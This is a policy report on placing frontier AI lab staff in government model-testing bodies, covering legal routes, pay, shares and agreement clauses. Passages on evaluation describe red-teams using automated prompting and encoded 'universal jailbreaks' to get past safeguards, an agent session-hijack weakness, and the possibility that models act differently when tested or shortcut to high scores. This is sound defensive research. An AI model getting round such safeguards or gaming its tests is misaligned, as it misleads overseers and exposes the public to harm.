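# Seconding AI lab staff and other civilian experts into government AI evaluation and security bodies

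## What a secondment is and why governments borrow AI experts

A secondment is a fixed-term placement in which a person works for one organisation, the host body, while another, the home employer, continues to employ them or holds a job open for their return. US agencies usually call this a "detail" or an "assignment". Governments use secondments in many fields. They are now under discussion in artificial intelligence because a few public bodies test the most capable AI models, and many of the people who know those models best work for the companies that build them, known as frontier labs, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab engineer on secondment would spend months or years testing models for a government and then go back to the lab.

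As of late 2026, there is no public record of a frontier-lab employee being seconded to either of the two main testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have hired people who had left labs. AISI has also had academics who kept their university posts, and suppliers' engineers work inside other agencies. Some programmes would permit a lab secondment, such as the US Tech Force, a federal scheme that takes on technologists for fixed terms. AISI's careers page mentions secondments as a possible working arrangement but names no secondees, so there may have been placements that were not publicised.

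### Four arrangements that look like secondment

An arrangement is a secondment if the host body directs the person's daily work and the home employer expects the person back. Who pays the salary does not matter, since the two organisations can divide the cost in several ways. In a clear but unusual case from the UK, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, hired the senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme and then seconded that person straight back to the same job, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*.

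**Hiring a former lab employee** is the arrangement people most often mistake for secondment. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she joined the UK government in 2023, where she became AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became AISI's chief scientist. Neither had a lab job to return to. Hires can still leave their posts. Irving has since left his, and Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 to become AISI's vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced.

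**Borrowing an academic** can take the legal form of a secondment, and the difference lies in the home employer. Yarin Gal became research director of AISI's forerunner in 2023 while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. A university does not sell frontier models, so Gal was not testing his other employer's product. (An academic may have grants or consulting work from a lab, which is a separate problem.)

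**A supplier's embedded engineer** sits in a government office but works for the supplier, usually under a contract to make the supplier's product useful to the agency. Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, are an example.

**An embedded evaluator** goes the other way, from an outside body into a lab. *We need more time* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 giving independent auditors employee-level access to frontier models. Such an auditor would examine the lab from inside without working for it.

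### What a pre-deployment evaluation involves

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards around them, before the developer releases it. The developer gives testers the model under a voluntary agreement, often in more than one version. Developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testers use these versions because, when a model refuses to discuss anthrax, they can't tell whether it could have given detailed information or none at all.

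The testers then set the model tasks in each area of concern. The AI Security Institute works on cyber attacks, the manipulation of people and whether a model could copy itself or do AI research unaided, among other things. One of its exercises is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A model that gets through half of the steps is closer to being dangerous than one that fails at the first, but a pass-or-fail mark would hide this. Designing measures of partial progress is therefore one of the jobs in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* (the centre's newest name).

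Testing the safeguards is a separate exercise called red-teaming, in which the testers play the attacker. The New York Times watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot declined, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it complied. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. AISI passes its findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

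Testers also have to judge whether their results are valid. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a possibility that AISI studies, or it may find a shortcut to a high score without doing the task. The developer's release plans largely determine the deadline for all this work. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Less of this work needs someone from a frontier lab than one might expect. Judging whether a recipe for a pathogen would work takes a biologist, and judging an exploit takes a security specialist. CAISI says its staff includes both, along with experienced measurement scientists. Even red-teaming does not obviously require a career at a lab. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard.

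Lab experience probably matters most in three areas. The first is getting a model to perform at its best, because a poor set-up makes a capable model look weak and the evaluation then understates the danger. The second is running large evaluations in a few days, which labs do routinely and few other employers do. The third is interpreting odd behaviour. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. They must therefore infer from the outside what someone who had helped train a similar model might recognise at once. This is the best argument for borrowing a lab's current staff, but it is awkward because some of what makes them useful is likely to be their employer's confidential knowledge.

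### The host bodies in late 2026

AISI is the larger of the two testing bodies. The UK government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified its creation on the grounds that governments must develop their own technical expertise to act responsibly on advanced AI. AISI has no regulatory power and tests models by agreement with their developers.

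That agreement is less secure than it used to look. In September 2026, the White House was reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A secondee to AISI can test only the models that the labs, and perhaps Washington, allow AISI to access.

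In July 2026 the government announced that responsibility for AISI would move from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, but at the end of November AISI's website still placed it in DSIT. By then its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham offered AISI's expertise to AI companies and other countries, which will presumably increase demand for its staff.

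The same July announcement, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), created the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister, while the Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service. Its job is to direct the government's AI strategy and spread the use of AI across public services. A lab employee placed there would be close to decisions about what the state does with AI, and possibly about what it buys, but would not ordinarily test models. Apart from its name and some of its people, the Taskforce has no connection with the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, from which AISI grew.

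Since the end of September 2026, NIST has called the US centre CAISI by a new name, CAISSI, which is spelled out in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. TechRadar's *Yes, we will make that change* reports that President Trump had just signed an executive order directing agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. The older abbreviation is still more convenient, because the centre's testing agreements and most of the writing about it date from before the change.

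CAISI has testing agreements with five labs. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, when NIST also said that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to fit the centre's new directives. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements are voluntary, like AISI's. They allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed its website's section on the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

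CAISI formally reports to the director of NIST, but its chain of command has been unsettled for most of the year. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted anonymously in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House altogether. Anyone planning a secondment to CAISI would first need to find out whom the secondee would work for.

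CAISI employs only US citizens, while AISI can take people of almost any nationality for its technical roles. At the end of September, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring, but one takes researchers through a National Academies fellowship, so some outside help is possible even when there are no vacancies.

### The money

AISI has £66 million a year and, by its own count, more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in total, so the exact headcount is uncertain, but either figure is far above the 30 or so technical researchers in its *Fourth progress report* of May 2024. CAISI receives about $10 million a year. AISI's budget is nearly nine times that, at about $88 million using the newspaper's exchange rate. The Associated Press put the ratio at about eight to one, and Transformer put it at almost six to one in funding and more than three to one in staff.

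The difference may show in the results. Transformer pointed out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Those documents are an imperfect measure of what either body found, because the labs write them.

Neither budget would pay for many people at lab salaries. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 job advertisement, puts most technical offers between £65,000 and £145,000, though senior leaders can earn more. An offer at the top of that range combines a base salary of £74,605 with a technical allowance of £70,395. The employer also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary alone, or about £21,600.

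The New York Times reported that many of AISI's staff had walked away from "multimillion-dollar pay packages" at AI companies. That is a journalist's description, not a salary survey, and packages this large usually include company shares, whose value can fall. But even $2 million, the lowest reading of that phrase, is about ten times AISI's ceiling of about $195,000. At $2 million each, CAISI's entire annual budget would cover five people.

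Secondment can get around this because the home employer can keep paying some or all of the salary. It is less clear whether governments need this workaround. AISI more than tripled its technical staff in about two years by hiring, and according to a Bloomberg column in Mint, many of those who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere took a pay cut. Some people will evidently resign from a lab to do this work. But hiring cannot supply experts who would come for a year but not permanently, or experts whose knowledge of a lab's methods is still current. Leung, for example, left OpenAI in 2023, and the methods have changed a great deal since then.

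### The Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023

The UK has already tried to bring in outside experts quickly. In June 2023, when the investor Ian Hogarth arrived to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, according to the Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023). By the end of October it had 150 years.

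The measure is crude. It counts years at a university, a non-profit and a company equally, and it does not show how many people could have run an evaluation of a new model on their own. But the team grew very quickly from almost nothing, through a mixture of arrangements. Gal kept his Oxford post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped to plan the research programme. Other researchers had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety organisations, and Leung came from OpenAI in the autumn. Outside organisations also helped, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release.

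Two people, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined the Taskforce expressly on secondment. They had co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, and they came to develop evaluations of the social effects of frontier models. Their secondment is the nearest documented precedent for a seconded evaluator, but their home organisation was a non-profit that worked on new forms of technology governance and had no frontier model for the Taskforce to test.

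Pay was the main obstacle even then. Hogarth said that persuading leading researchers to join the government was the hardest challenge he had faced, and wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *second progress report* (2023): "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." Despite the hurry, every appointment was subject to DSIT's conflicts-of-interest policy and to the business appointment rules, which govern the jobs people may take after leaving government.

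## Choosing the legal route and writing the agreement

A host body that wants a lab's expertise can hire one of its staff, buy the work from a supplier, cooperate with the lab while everyone keeps their own job, or arrange a secondment. Secondment takes the most setting up because it needs a legal basis, the consent of the host, the home employer and the secondee, and rules for someone with two employers. The other options are therefore worth ruling out first.

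Hiring gives the host the most control, because the employee answers to one organisation and has no lab job to return to. Direct-hire authority, under which NIST has advertised CAISI posts, can speed up hiring by letting an agency skip much of the usual competition in occupations where candidates are scarce. If the person is willing to resign from the lab and accept the salary, the host has little reason to second them.

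A contract suits work that the host can specify in advance, such as a testing tool or a month of red-teaming by an independent firm. It works poorly when the host wants an expert to join its team, because US procurement rules generally forbid an agency to supervise a contractor's employees as if they were its own staff, so the supplier's manager has to stay in charge. A contract with a frontier lab would also make the lab a paid supplier to the body that tests it.

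Cooperation at arm's length has the best record so far. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI access to models, documentation, internal tools and details of their safeguards, and nobody appears to have changed employers for it. The lawyer Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, summarised what came of this:

- Both institutes attacked successive versions of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of its Claude models. They got past them with disguised or encoded requests and with "universal jailbreaks", which work on many different questions. Anthropic changed the design of the filters in response.
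- CAISI found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf online. Under certain conditions an attacker could take control of a session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.
- AISI tested the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI had given it "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse requests, and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors for dangerous use.

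The companies had an interest in presenting this work as a success, and we can't tell from their accounts what the testers missed. But the redesign is some evidence that the testers found real problems, since a company would not usually redesign a product just to please them. Testers with this much access seem able to do most of what a secondee could do to find holes in a particular lab's safeguards, without the conflict of interest.

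Its weakness is that the lab decides what to show and for how long. The testers also may not learn the lab's own evaluation techniques, which people tend to pick up by working next to someone who uses them. The best reason for a secondment is therefore to build up the host's own methods, and a host should be able to name something the secondee would do that the lab's engineers could not do on a call.

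### The American statutes

US federal law restricts agencies from accepting free labour and makes it a crime for most federal employees to take an outside salary for their government work. A staff exchange with a private firm therefore generally needs its own statute, and Congress has passed only a few, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges*.

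**Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments** are the best-known route, but lab employees cannot use them because for-profit companies are not eligible home employers. The regulation, in the eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), limits eligibility to state, local and tribal governments, accredited American universities and colleges, and "other organizations", which are associations of governments or public officials, certain non-profits and federally funded research centres. The statute, in FindLaw's *5 U.S.C. § 3371*, has the same list.

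Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company do not avoid this restriction by being public benefit corporations, which commit themselves to a social purpose but still have shareholders. An organisation seeking certification must submit its nonprofit statement from the Internal Revenue Service. Even a nonprofit that tests AI models might not qualify, because one of its principal functions must be to offer research, advice or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management.

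The Act works well for academics. Someone who has held a career post at an American university for at least 90 days can go to an agency for up to two years, and the parties can agree to extend that by another two. After four continuous years, the person must return to the university for at least 12 months, and a break of 60 days or less does not restart the four-year count. The agency and the university can divide the salary as they like. The assignment ends automatically if the person leaves the university, so a professor who left for a job at OpenAI halfway through would also lose the government post.

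**Special government employees** can come from anywhere, including a lab. Under title 18 of the US Code, an agency may appoint them, with or without pay, for up to 130 days of temporary work in any 365-day period, or about half a working year. The ban on outside salaries does not apply to them, so the lab can keep paying them. Elon Musk held this status in 2025 while running companies including xAI.

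The conflict-of-interest law on financial interests still applies, so the status does not permit a lab employee to test their own lab's model. The 130-day limit is also awkward, because a major release can occupy a testing team for weeks at short notice, and an expert who has used up their days by August can't help with a model that arrives in September. This route is better suited to advisers who help design evaluations than to testers who run them.

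**The Defense Department's exchange** is much closer to an ordinary secondment. PolicyRisk's *Public-private Talent Exchange* reproduces section 1599g of title 10, which allows the department (now also called the Department of War) to take an employee from a private-sector organisation for three months to two years, renewable up to four years in total. The home employer pays the salary and benefits and may not recover them through a federal contract. At least a fifth of each year's assignments must come from small businesses.

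Two of the conditions would make it hard to use the exchange for testing frontier models. Secondees may not do "inherently governmental" work, meaning decisions so closely tied to public authority that only government staff should make them. A secondee could probably run a test, but probably could not decide how the government should respond to the result. Until 2021 the Secretary of Defense could permit inherently governmental work by written request, but Congress removed that exception.

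The condition on information is stricter. A secondee may not see trade secrets, or any other non-public information that has commercial value to the home employer. Suppose an OpenAI engineer joined a Defense Department team that tests models. The engineer could not look at an unreleased Anthropic model, because OpenAI would profit from knowing the model's weaknesses. The law on financial interests would also rule out work on OpenAI's own models. The engineer could still work on openly available models, build testing infrastructure and train permanent staff. That work is useful, but a host that expected help with the next major release would not get it.

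Congress loosened one restriction on the exchange in its legislation for the 2026 fiscal year, which exempted private-sector participants from section 207 of title 18. That section restricts former officials' dealings with their old agencies. The Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the example of a contractor's engineer, who previously could not communicate with the former office for one to two years after returning to the company but may now do so immediately and freely. The department presents the change as a way to attract better people, and it may well work. At a testing body, though, someone who had just helped to examine AI models could return to a lab and start contacting the examiners on the lab's behalf.

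**The intelligence agencies' exchange** has similar terms. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334* summary, it covers for-profit and non-profit organisations, and the home employer again pays, although agencies may reimburse small businesses. Assignments last from three months to two years and can be renewed for one more year, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places Appendix 1* (2021). Under this exchange, the head of an agency can still ask in writing for a secondee to do inherently governmental work, which on paper makes it the more flexible route for classified testing.

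Neither exchange places anyone at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal hiring and guest researcher arrangements, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* adds collaborations with non-profits. A guest researcher normally works at NIST under a written agreement while staying on the home employer's payroll. This may be the closest CAISI can come to a true secondment on its own. But a guest is not a federal employee, and the ethics statutes may not apply automatically, so the agreement would have to include the rules that the Defense Department gets from its statute.

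(A few technology executives have also taken commissions in the Army Reserve, a military route that would not place anyone in a civilian testing body.)

### The Tech Force

The largest current American scheme for bringing technologists into government is the US Tech Force, which the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025. OPM named 29 initial partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google Public Sector, the part of Google that sells to governments. Anthropic is the only one of the five labs with CAISI testing agreements that has no connection to the list.

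Most recruits are early-career technologists who apply on their own. A lab employee would more likely come through the industry track described in the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026). A partner company nominates candidates for this track, and OPM sends them a link to a job announcement that does not appear in public searches. Nominees still have to pass a technical assessment, a résumé review and interviews. The agency then appoints them under Schedule A(r), a hiring authority for fellowships and exchanges that avoids the ordinary competitive process. An appointment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it to four.

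These recruits are full federal employees. Commerce appoints them at grade GS-14 or its equivalent, near the top of the general pay scale, and can use other grades if needed. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) gave a salary range of about $130,000 to $195,000 across GS-13 and GS-14, while Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* gave $150,000 to $200,000. Partner companies do not pay their engineering managers while they serve. The managers "effectively take a leave of absence", in the words of OPM's director, Scott Kupor, and can return to their old jobs afterwards. For them the Tech Force is in substance a secondment, though legally they are temporary employees.

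Kupor also said that they would not have to sell their shares. Nextgov quoted Rob Shriver, a former acting director of OPM, whose first question about such a programme was what rules it had against conflicts of interest. Kupor said OPM had "run down all the various conflict issues" and did not expect them to keep people out. Commerce's policy, published three months later, is more cautious. It calls for a detailed analysis of each industry-track candidate's duties, because a fellow may not work on anything that directly and predictably affects their own finances or those of their outside employer. For someone on leave from OpenAI, that restriction would cover a large part of CAISI's work.

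The programme has grown more slowly than planned. OPM wanted 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026. By May agencies had hired about 200 people, of whom 10 had started work, and by June about 60 had started. A shortage of candidates did not cause the delay. On 2 June Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available, including those from a cyber scholarship scheme. On 17 November he said about 500 people were at work, half the goal for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

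Officials quoted by FedScoop blamed long onboarding and federal hiring preferences for military veterans. Security clearances may also have contributed. *US Tech Force*, an analysis published by the legal think tank LawAI soon after the launch, warned that clearances usually take two to six months or more and noted that each agency would have to fund its own fellows. Still, 500 people in less than a year is about double the number that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired in its first year.

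There is no public record of a Tech Force placement in AI evaluation, at CAISI or elsewhere. The programme's published project types are AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital services, and Commerce was recruiting software engineers, data engineers and product managers. LawAI argued that AI evaluation would fit the programme and might attract better applicants, since few employers outside government can offer work so close to national security.

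Commerce's policy does not prevent CAISI from asking for fellows. Bureau heads set fellows' work, so the director of NIST would do so for CAISI. Where OPM allows the exemption, fellows do not count towards the department's staffing limit, so the main obstacle would be paying GS-14 salaries from CAISI's small budget. OPM has also begun to create versions of the scheme for single agencies. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans* mentions a NASA Force and a War Force. A version for AI testing would be a modest next step, though it would need a better answer to Shriver's question than Kupor gave.

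### British inward secondments

The UK does not need a special statute for each exchange. By law, departments must choose civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which oversees recruitment, allows exceptions. One exception lets a department bring in someone on secondment from an outside organisation, including a company, normally for up to two years. The home employer keeps the person on its payroll, and the department may repay all, some or none of the salary. This is the obvious route for a lab employee going to AISI.

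The flexibility is convenient, but officials have to settle more in the agreement. British officials must write the restrictions for each secondee from scratch, guided by general rules on conduct and conflicts, whereas Defense Department officials can look up in section 1599g what a secondee may not see.

Industry 100 is a part-time alternative in cyber security. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has run it since 2017. Companies lend specialists to the centre, commonly for between a day a week and a day a month, and keep paying them. The secondees need security clearance.

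AISI could copy the scheme cheaply, and the secondees' knowledge would stay current because they would spend most of the week at the lab. But dividing the week this way is a problem when AISI is testing the lab's models. In cyber security, the centre and the companies are mostly defending themselves against the same attackers, whereas when AISI tests a model, it is examining the company. An engineer who worked on AISI's unpublished test methods on Monday and prepared a model for release on Tuesday would have to keep the two jobs separate in their head every week. A part-time scheme might work for general advice or for training AISI's staff, but it is a bad fit for live evaluations.

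### The Blair Institute and Faculty placements

openDemocracy (2026) uncovered the details of three placements in DSIT that show what can go wrong when the paperwork is private. All three took place while AISI was part of the department, but none is known to have involved testing models.

In October 2024 Faculty, a British company that sells AI software and consultancy, sent a mid-level employee to DSIT for four months. The next month the Tony Blair Institute placed a senior policy adviser, Tom Westgarth, in the department for 11 months at its own expense. Westgarth said on his LinkedIn page that he advised on the delivery of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main AI strategy, and gave a "strategic steer" on its priorities. openDemocracy inferred that he had a key role in drafting the plan, but the words it quoted don't go that far. Even so, an outside organisation was paying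 someone who helped steer national AI policy.

The third placement was Laura Gilbert's. openDemocracy reported that the Blair Institute had hired her and seconded her back to her old job. She had founded the data science team in 10 Downing Street and the government's AI incubator, and her return might have exploited a loophole in the rules against former officials lobbying their colleagues. Gilbert said she had returned briefly, on secondment from the Ellison Institute of Technology, to hand over to an interim replacement while her team moved into DSIT. The Blair Institute also said she was helping with the transfer.

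The sources differ on who her home employer was. OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert*, a biographical page, lists her as an Ellison Institute employee seconded for one day a week each to the Blair Institute and DSIT. If that is right, she answered to three organisations, and a conflict check that covered only the Blair Institute would have missed her employer. The Ellison Institute's founder, Larry Ellison, also co-founded Oracle, which sells technology to governments.

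Before these placements, Faculty had lent an employee to Peter Kyle, who became the minister in charge of DSIT after the 2024 election. The employee worked one day a week for two months during the campaign, and Labour declared the help as a donation worth £36,000, or about £600 an hour by openDemocracy's calculation. The consultancy Public Digital also lent Kyle a senior employee, Emily Middleton, whom DSIT later appointed as a senior civil servant. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, but they came from other departments, and openDemocracy did not show that the placements helped Faculty win them.

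The government said it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise and that its usual propriety and ethics rules applied to all secondees. It would not say what the Faculty employee had worked on. The reporting does not show that anyone broke a rule, and the work may have been harmless. But the department had published no description of the duties to point to when a journalist asked. A testing body depends more on its reputation for independence than a policy department does, so it should publish each secondee's home employer, secondment dates, salary source and a short description of their duties on the day they arrive.

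### The European Union's stricter rule

The European Commission has long borrowed staff as "seconded national experts", mainly from national, regional and local administrations and from international organisations. It can make exceptions, chiefly for universities and research bodies that do not distribute profits. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, could therefore borrow an engineer from a French regulator but could not ordinarily borrow one from Mistral, the French lab. The home employer keeps paying the expert's salary, and the Commission adds an allowance. A secondment can last up to four years, or six in exceptional cases, and the expert must act solely in the interests of the EU.

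The EU's AI Act is just as strict about outside advice. It sets up a scientific panel of independent experts who support the AI Office and can alert it to models that may pose serious risks across the Union. Members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must publish a declaration of interests. Someone on leave from a lab with a job to return to would be very unlikely to count as independent.

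This leaves fewer candidates who know how frontier models are built. The Commission has good reason to accept that, because it can fine the companies it supervises, and a company would challenge any fine that rested on the work of a rival's employee. AISI and CAISI have no such power and test by agreement, so they can be more flexible. If either became a regulator, it would need to reconsider its secondments from labs.

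### The routes compared

| Route | Eligible home employers | Who pays | Maximum term | Ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (US) | Governments, American universities, some non-profits, federally funded research centres; no companies | Agency and home employer agree a split | 2 years, plus 2 | Main federal conflict-of-interest statutes |
| Special government employee (US) | Any | Agency, home employer or nobody | 130 days in any 365 | Federal statutes in a modified form |
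| Defense Department exchange (US) | Private-sector organisations | Home employer | 2 years, up to 4 in total | Listed federal statutes, without the post-employment limits of section 207 |
| Intelligence exchange (US) | Companies and non-profits | Home employer; agencies may reimburse small businesses | 2 years, plus 1 | Ethics and conflict rules for agency staff |
| Tech Force (US) | Any; partner companies can nominate | Agency | 2 years, up to 4 in total | All rules for federal employees |
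| Inward secondment (UK) | Any | Negotiable | Normally 2 years | Civil service conduct rules and the department's conflict policy |
| Industry 100 (UK) | Mainly companies | Home employer | Part-time, agreed case by case | The centre's own terms and security vetting |
| Seconded national expert (EU) | Public administrations, international organisations, some non-profit research bodies | Home employer, plus an EU allowance | 4 years, exceptionally 6 | Duty to act only in the EU's interests |

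For a full-time placement at CAISI, a lab employee's realistic choices are the Tech Force and a guest researcher agreement. The Tech Force has clearer rules but means giving up the lab's salary. At AISI, the employee would use an ordinary inward secondment. A placement is easier to arrange for an academic in either country.

### The clauses an agreement needs

The host, the home employer and the secondee should sign one document before the work starts, whatever the legal route. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act and the Defense Department's exchange both require a written agreement of this kind. For a secondment from a frontier lab, the agreement should cover at least the following.

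- **Duties.** The agreement should name the projects the secondee will work on and the models they may not touch. "Supporting the evaluation team" is too vague, because a team may test the home employer's model one month and its closest rival's the next. The clause should also reserve certain decisions for permanent staff, such as whether to publish a finding or warn a minister. If the duties change, the host should repeat the conflict check and all three parties should sign the change. Rules on recusal can then refer to a definite list.

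- **Line manager.** One named employee of the host should set the secondee's tasks and assess their work. The lab's managers should not assign work, ask for progress reports or base a bonus on what the lab thinks of the results. It also has to be clear whether the secondee may manage others. The Tech Force recruits company managers in order to lead teams, whereas the Department of Homeland Security's exchange forbids managerial and supervisory work and keeps participants out of the chain of command, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places Appendix 2* (2021). For a testing body the Homeland Security rule is safer, since a secondee who supervised permanent evaluators could shape findings on models that they were not allowed to test themselves.

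- **Pay.** The clause should state who pays the salary, pension, travel and any allowance, and whether the secondee's company shares go on vesting, a question on which the Justice Department has given an opinion. It should also prevent the lab from recovering the cost indirectly. The Defense Department's statute does this by forbidding the company to charge a secondee's pay to any federal contract. A lab that sells models to the government could otherwise lend an engineer "free" and add the salary to its next invoice.

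- **Intellectual property.** A lab's employment contract commonly gives the lab whatever its employees invent or write. Unless the agreement overrides that term, the lab might claim a test that the secondee wrote for the government, and with it advance knowledge of the questions. The host should own the tests, code and results, while the lab keeps what it owned before and licenses any tools the secondee brings along. American agencies should not assume that the law has settled this for them. Section 1599g treats a secondee as a government employee only for listed purposes such as ethics and liability for accidents, and copyright and patents are not on the list.

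- **Confidentiality.** The duty has to run in both directions. The secondee must not take the host's unpublished methods or other companies' information back to the lab, and the host must not press them for the lab's trade secrets. Homeland Security makes participants sign a nondisclosure agreement that covers non-public information. The Defense Department's bar on commercially valuable information goes further, but a testing body can hardly apply so broad a bar to every project, so it needs to specify which files and systems the secondee can open. The duty should continue after the secondment ends, and the lab should agree in writing not to ask for what the secondee has learned.

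- **Recall.** Under the Defense Department's statute, the company can end an assignment at any time and for any reason. Applied to model testing, that would allow a lab to pull out its engineer in the week before a release, or as soon as the findings became unwelcome. The host should ask for a minimum notice period, a written reason and a promise that the lab will not recall anyone during a test except in an emergency. It should also avoid depending on one secondee for any test that it could not finish without them.

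- **Termination.** The host needs the power to end the placement at once for a breach of confidentiality or an undeclared conflict, and to cut off access to its systems on the same day. For ordinary endings, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act's 30 days' notice, with a statement of reasons, is a sensible default. Its automatic ending when the person leaves the home employer is also worth copying, because a secondee who moves from one lab to another in mid-placement brings a new set of conflicts that nobody has checked. Financial penalties need more care. A Defense Department secondee who breaks the agreement without good reason can owe the government all the expenses of the assignment, and the clause should make clear that a secondee whom the lab has recalled owes nothing.

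## Settling pay and company shares

Company shares are usually the hardest part of the pay clause for a secondee from a frontier lab. They can be worth more than the salary, and their value depends on how well the lab does, which is a conflict of interest for someone who may be helping a government decide whether AI models are dangerous.

### Who pays the salary

If the home employer pays, the secondee's salary, pension and health insurance continue unchanged. This arrangement is the easiest to agree on but the riskiest for a testing body. The host has little reason to ask whether it needs someone who costs it nothing, while the lab has a reason to offer people wherever that would benefit the lab. The secondee also still depends on the lab for income. Smaller companies can rarely afford to lend staff for free, so the host would learn mostly from the richest labs.

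If the host pays, as in the US Tech Force, the secondee depends on the government for their salary and the host has a reason to use their time well. But the secondee usually takes a pay cut. The people who can most easily live on a government salary for a year are those who already own a lot of company stock, so the arrangement may attract the secondees with the largest shareholdings.

Under reimbursement, which British secondments allow, the secondee stays on the lab's payroll and the government pays back some or all of the cost. CAISI could not afford full reimbursement at a lab's rates, and a lab that bore none of the salary might send whomever it could best spare. It makes more sense to reimburse only what the host would pay its own staff for the same job, although the lab would then pay the rest and the secondee would still partly depend on it.

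Paying the secondee directly is usually worth the money for a testing body. An American host should also check the secondee's total pay, because high pay can bring restrictions after the secondment. According to the Knight Institute's *Applicability of the Post-Employment Restrictions of 18 U.S.C. § 207(c)*, the Justice Department has applied one such restriction, with some exceptions, to university staff on assignment at the Energy Department who earned above a set level.

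### The American ban on outside pay

Section 209 of title 18 of the US Code limits an American host's choice by making it a crime for a federal employee to receive salary, or a supplement to salary, from any source other than the US government as compensation for government work. Both the employee and whoever pays them can go to prison.

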